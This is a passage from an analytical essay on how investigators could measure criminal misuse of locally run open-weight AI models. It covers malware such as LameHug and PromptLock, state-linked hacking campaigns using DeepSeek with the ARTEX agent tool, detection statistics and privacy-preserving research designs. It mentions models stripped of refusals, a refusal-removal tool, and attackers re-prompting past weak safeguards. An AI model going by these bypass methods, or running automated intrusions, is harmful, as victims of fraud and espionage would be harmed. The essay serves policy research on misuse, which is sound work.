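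Using an open-weight model can also leave logs with a provider. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models but also sells access to them on its own servers, and anyone who uses that service leaves records with DeepSeek. Someone who runs the model on a rented server leaves a billing record with the cloud company, but probably no prompts. Only someone who runs it on their own hardware leaves no record with either company. News reports that an attacker "used DeepSeek" often don't distinguish between these cases.

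### Traces that remain

Malware sometimes contains the name of the model it uses. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands. The program sent its requests through Hugging Face's servers, so the open-weight model was hosted rather than run locally. A month later, the security company ESET described PromptLock, ransomware designed to get its code from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. This was much closer to local inference, but PromptLock was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study. In both cases, analysts could identify the model because the program had to specify it. They would have no such evidence if someone used a model at home to write ordinary malware and then deleted the conversation.

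Victims' networks provide another kind of evidence. The FBI's alert of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), draws on victims' reports and the FBI's own investigations. It lists signs of an automated attack, such as decisions faster than a person could make and rapid changes to failed requests. These signs can show that an AI agent was at work, and sometimes which attack program controlled it, but they rarely identify the model. The program in most of the reports is ARTEX, which can work with any language model, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

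On a seized device, police may find a runtime, the model's files and a history of conversations, which together would show local use more convincingly than any download record. But they usually need another reason to seize the device, and a careful user can delete or encrypt the history. A model on the disk also doesn't prove that the device's owner used it for the crime.

Images may themselves carry evidence of misuse. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines how investigators could trace sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent. Some models add a watermark, a faint signal that identifies the model. If police find a watermarked image on a suspect's computer, the watermark and other evidence may help them establish whether the suspect made the image or only downloaded it. Studies disagree about whether further training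 of a model can remove its watermark, and people who share abusive images rarely explain how they made them.

Counts of published images and videos also cannot measure how much misuse involves local models. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse material, reported that AI-generated abuse videos increased by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025. The increase is strong evidence of growing harm, but it does not show how many of the videos came from local models. Such counts also omit material that its maker never shares.

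An employer that manages its employees' laptops can see more than most outsiders. It can list the installed programs, search for model files, and block runtimes it hasn't approved. It can also offer a local model on a central server and log the requests there. If the translator from the earlier example worked for a law firm, the firm could find LM Studio by inspecting her work laptop, even if she had only used it offline. But it would have no right to inspect her home computer, and no employer monitors a criminal who works alone.

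### Documented cases

An NPR report published by Michigan Public in May 2026 gives three examples involving models without refusals. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, according to the non-profit Counter Extremism Project. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with models stripped of refusals. The security company Alice found that someone seeking help with scam calls on a cybercrime forum was recommended a tool that removes refusals.

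All three cases became known because people wrote about them where others could read it. The first two are claims that nobody appears to have checked against a device or a log. The third shows interest, and perhaps intent, but not that anyone ran a model. Local use is plausible in each case because stripped models are mostly distributed as downloads, but some websites offer them as a hosted service.

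The better-documented cases involve hacking, and DeepSeek appears in most of them. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent and set the agent to search for weaknesses in organisations' systems. Unit 42 had evidence from one of the agent's sessions. The automated attempts Unit 42 describes failed, and the campaign as a whole had limited impact.

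A larger campaign became public in October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work because the attackers' control server was intermittently exposed to the internet. No government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings.

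In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) adds that the second model remains unidentified and that the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning in a single intrusion. Even spread over the campaign's full 11 days, that is an average of nearly 1,500 tokens a second. Software can reuse some text it has already processed, but this volume suggests powerful servers rather than a laptop. The servers could have belonged to the attackers, a cloud company or DeepSeek.

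*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes another attack, on Taiwan's government in July, in which up to eight agents worked for four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security company Dream analysed the attack tool but couldn't determine which model powered it. Lee also describes findings by the Taiwanese company TeamT5 about Chinese state-affiliated groups that used DeepSeek and other open models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that those groups more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to AI.

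| Case | How the model became known | Did it run locally? |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | The malware named it | No, it ran on a hosted service |
| PromptLock, 2025 | The program named it | Designed for Ollama, but a research prototype |
| Pro-ISIS chat room, 2026 | The user called it "uncensored" | Unknown |
| Accounts on X, 2026 | The users described it | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| Cybercrime forum, 2026 | A post recommended a tool | No evidence of use |
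| Hacker found by Unit 42, 2026 | Evidence from an agent's session | Poireault does not say |
| Taiwan's government, 2026 | Investigators could not identify it | Unknown |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5, 2026 | Lee does not explain | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike's October case, 2026 | Probably the recovered transcripts | Unclear, but unlikely on a laptop |

None of these accounts establishes that a criminal ran a model on their own hardware, but that is only weak evidence that criminals don't. In the hacking cases, investigators were trying to find out who attacked whom and how, and where the model ran made little difference to the victims.

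Official assessments don't settle the question either. In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that most cyber threat groups were almost certain to focus on using or repurposing commercial and open-source models. The forecast covers both kinds of model and doesn't include an estimate of how many attackers would run one themselves.

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed their low cost to attack programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers who buy from a reseller are using a hosted model, and those who use an open model can also access it through a provider. The statement is good evidence that open models contribute to attacks, but it includes no figure for local inference.

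*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui, who says the safeguards on the older models attackers use are easy to overcome. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents. Loui's remark suggests that many attackers have little need for a model with its safeguards removed, since they can keep starting new sessions until an ordinary model produces what they want.

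### What finding no cases shows

The lack of a confirmed criminal case in the table could mean that there are few such cases or that investigators rarely recognise them. If every case has the same chance d of detection, and the detections are independent, the probability of finding none of n cases is:

P(none found) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each case of misuse has a 1% chance of being detected, the probability of missing all of 298 cases is just over 5%. Finding none is therefore compatible with up to about 300 cases at 95% confidence. When the chance of detection, d, is small, this upper limit is close to 3 ÷ d.

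| Chance of detecting each case | Most cases compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The table gives upper limits, not estimates, and the true number of cases could be zero in every row. At a 1% chance of detection, a single confirmed case would raise the limit to about 470, so finding only one would not show that the total was close to one.

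Nobody has measured the chance of detection, but 1% is plausible. Suppose victims report half of the crimes, investigators recognise AI involvement in 20% of the reported crimes, establish which model it was and where it ran in 20% of those, and publish half of their results. The chance that a case becomes publicly known is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%. The steps with the lowest rates in this example are recognising the AI and tracing the model, so even excellent policing of the crimes themselves would leave most local cases hidden.

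The chance of detection also depends heavily on the crime. After a major terrorist attack, police would probably seize and closely examine every device the attackers owned. If they had a 50% chance of finding a local model that had helped, finding no cases would make it unlikely that local models had helped with more than about four such attacks. The chance of detecting someone who privately makes abusive images and never shares them might be close to zero, so the absence of known cases is almost no evidence that such private misuse is rare.

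The limit of 300 also assumes that each fraud is detected independently of the others. If one gang commits 300 frauds with the same well-hidden laptop, police will probably discover either the whole series or none of it. The limit then no longer holds, because police who find nothing can conclude only that they haven't caught this gang.

On 3 November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had been rising markedly since September. The two statements may measure slightly different things, but they suggest that even an increase in noisy attacks, which the NCSC says are easy to detect, can last for many weeks before an agency describes it in public.

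Treating a partial view as complete can cause the same error in the other direction. The Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert that mentions over 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. The FBI says the total is likely much higher once private networks are included, so this count, like that of exposed Ollama servers, is only a minimum.

### Comparing hosted and local misuse

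Comparing misuse of hosted and local models fairly requires a rate, which is the number of cases divided by the number of users. Both numbers are uncertain for local models, so published cases alone don't show which kind people misuse more. The table uses invented cases and the earlier estimate of 2 million to 40 million monthly local users.

| | Hosted model | Local models, low rate | Local models, high rate |
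|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of cases detected (assumed) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Estimated cases | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Users | 100 million | 40 million | 2 million |
| Cases per million users | 20 | 2.5 | 500 |

The hosted model has 100 times as many known cases, yet misuse of local models could be an eighth as common per user or 25 times as common. Better detection data alone would not resolve this. Even if researchers knew that they detected exactly 10% of local cases, the rate could be anywhere from 2.5 to 50 per million users because the number of users is uncertain, so they could not tell whether it was higher or lower than the hosted rate.

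Even if fraud rates on hosted and local models could be compared reliably, the local rate might be higher because banned fraudsters switched to local models, not because running a model locally encourages fraud. If a provider bans 500 fraudsters and they all switch, the hosted rate falls and the local rate rises, though the amount of fraud stays the same.

Provider threat reports also bias the published record toward hosted models from companies that investigate and publish, because each report describes misuse that a company found in its own logs. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed a year of Anthropic's threat intelligence, notes that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. Capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid detection, so the reports probably understate what those attackers do.

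The bias also affects comparisons between hosted models. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report on criminal use of their products. Some of the attackers who used DeepSeek may have used the company's own service, in which case records of their use would exist but be unpublished. A reader who counts threat reports could therefore wrongly conclude that the most dangerous models are those from the companies that are best at investigating misuse.

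Reports from security companies partly correct the bias of relying on one provider's logs, because they draw on evidence from victims and attackers' servers. But they have other biases, because the companies sell protection against the threats they describe. The companies are also more likely to identify the model used when attackers carelessly leave transcripts where others can find them.

### Learning more without reading prompts

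The simplest improvement would be a shared database of incidents. Police, victims and security companies could submit cases on a standard form, stating which model was involved, how they know, and whether it ran on a hosted service, a rented server or the offender's own machine. The form would have to allow "unknown" as an answer, because published cases usually don't show whether investigators tried and failed to find out where the model ran or never tried.

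Reports from separate sources could also help estimate how many cases are missing from the records. Suppose police list 60 incidents involving local models in a year, security companies list 40, and eight appear on both lists. The capture-recapture formula from earlier gives 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300 incidents. This estimate would probably be too low, since serious incidents are more likely to reach both lists, and it would leave out private misuse. A rise in reports in a later year could reflect greater awareness of the database rather than more misuse.

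Incident reporting intrudes little on ordinary users because it begins with a suspected harm. Many people who share Gladstein's concerns would therefore probably accept it, although a government could still misuse it by reporting a protest as an incident. To calculate a misuse rate, researchers would also need a count of users, such as the anonymous installation counts that OpenClaw designed.

Access to Hugging Face's logs would let outside researchers answer different questions, such as whether the downloads of a safety-stripped model came from a few automated systems or from thousands of people, and whether interest moved elsewhere when the company removed a model. Researchers could also check the methods that Longpre and colleagues used on these logs and apply them to safety-stripped models.

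Download logs are much less suitable for finding individual offenders. Suppose a million people download stripped models and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, intend to commit a crime. If a program that searches the logs for suspicious patterns flags 80% of the offenders and 2% of everyone else, it will flag 800 offenders and 19,980 innocent people. Only about one in 26 of the flagged people would be an offender. A program using real download patterns might well do worse. Mai and colleagues consider it an open problem which signals from hubs, if any, predict malicious use, and they warn that much of the information on hubs is self-reported and easy to fake.

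Access rules would also have to protect the people in the logs. A list of one person's downloads could endanger a dissident, even if it included no prompts. Hugging Face could run researchers' analyses on its own systems, release only totals for large groups, and refuse requests for individual records. These rules would limit what outsiders could learn but preserve the trends and totals that the research is meant to measure.

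Too much pressure on the hub could make its logs less useful. According to Michigan Public, the developer of the refusal-removal tool is already working to keep it available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down stripped models. Mai and colleagues note that the public signals disappear once models move to file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging channels. If people expected police to search the logs, some would leave the hub for that reason alone, including many with nothing to hide.

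Methods for identifying models could help when investigators already have evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes watermarks that developers embed in a model's parameters, and ways of working out whether one model is a modified version of another. Police could use these methods to trace the origin of a renamed model file on a seized computer, but the methods would not alert them to a machine that nobody had examined.

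Safety testing is also possible without any data on users. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce child abuse images, although the arrangement is not yet operating. Such tests can show which models are dangerous enough to deserve attention, but a model that can produce these images may have few users who want them.

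The missing data also create a problem for supporters of open release, who have no better way to prove that local misuse is rare than others have to prove that it is common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that poor information about how models spread and what people do with them makes it harder to weigh harms against benefits.

Police could produce some of the most useful evidence from devices they already hold. For example, they could take a random sample of computers seized in fraud investigations and record how many have a runtime and a model, whether the model is safety-stripped, and whether there is evidence that the suspect used it in the crime. If 20 of 1,000 devices showed such use, the share would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. The result would apply only to suspects whose devices police had seized,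 and deleted conversations would make it an underestimate. But it would measure local misuse in that group without monitoring the computers of people who are not under investigation.
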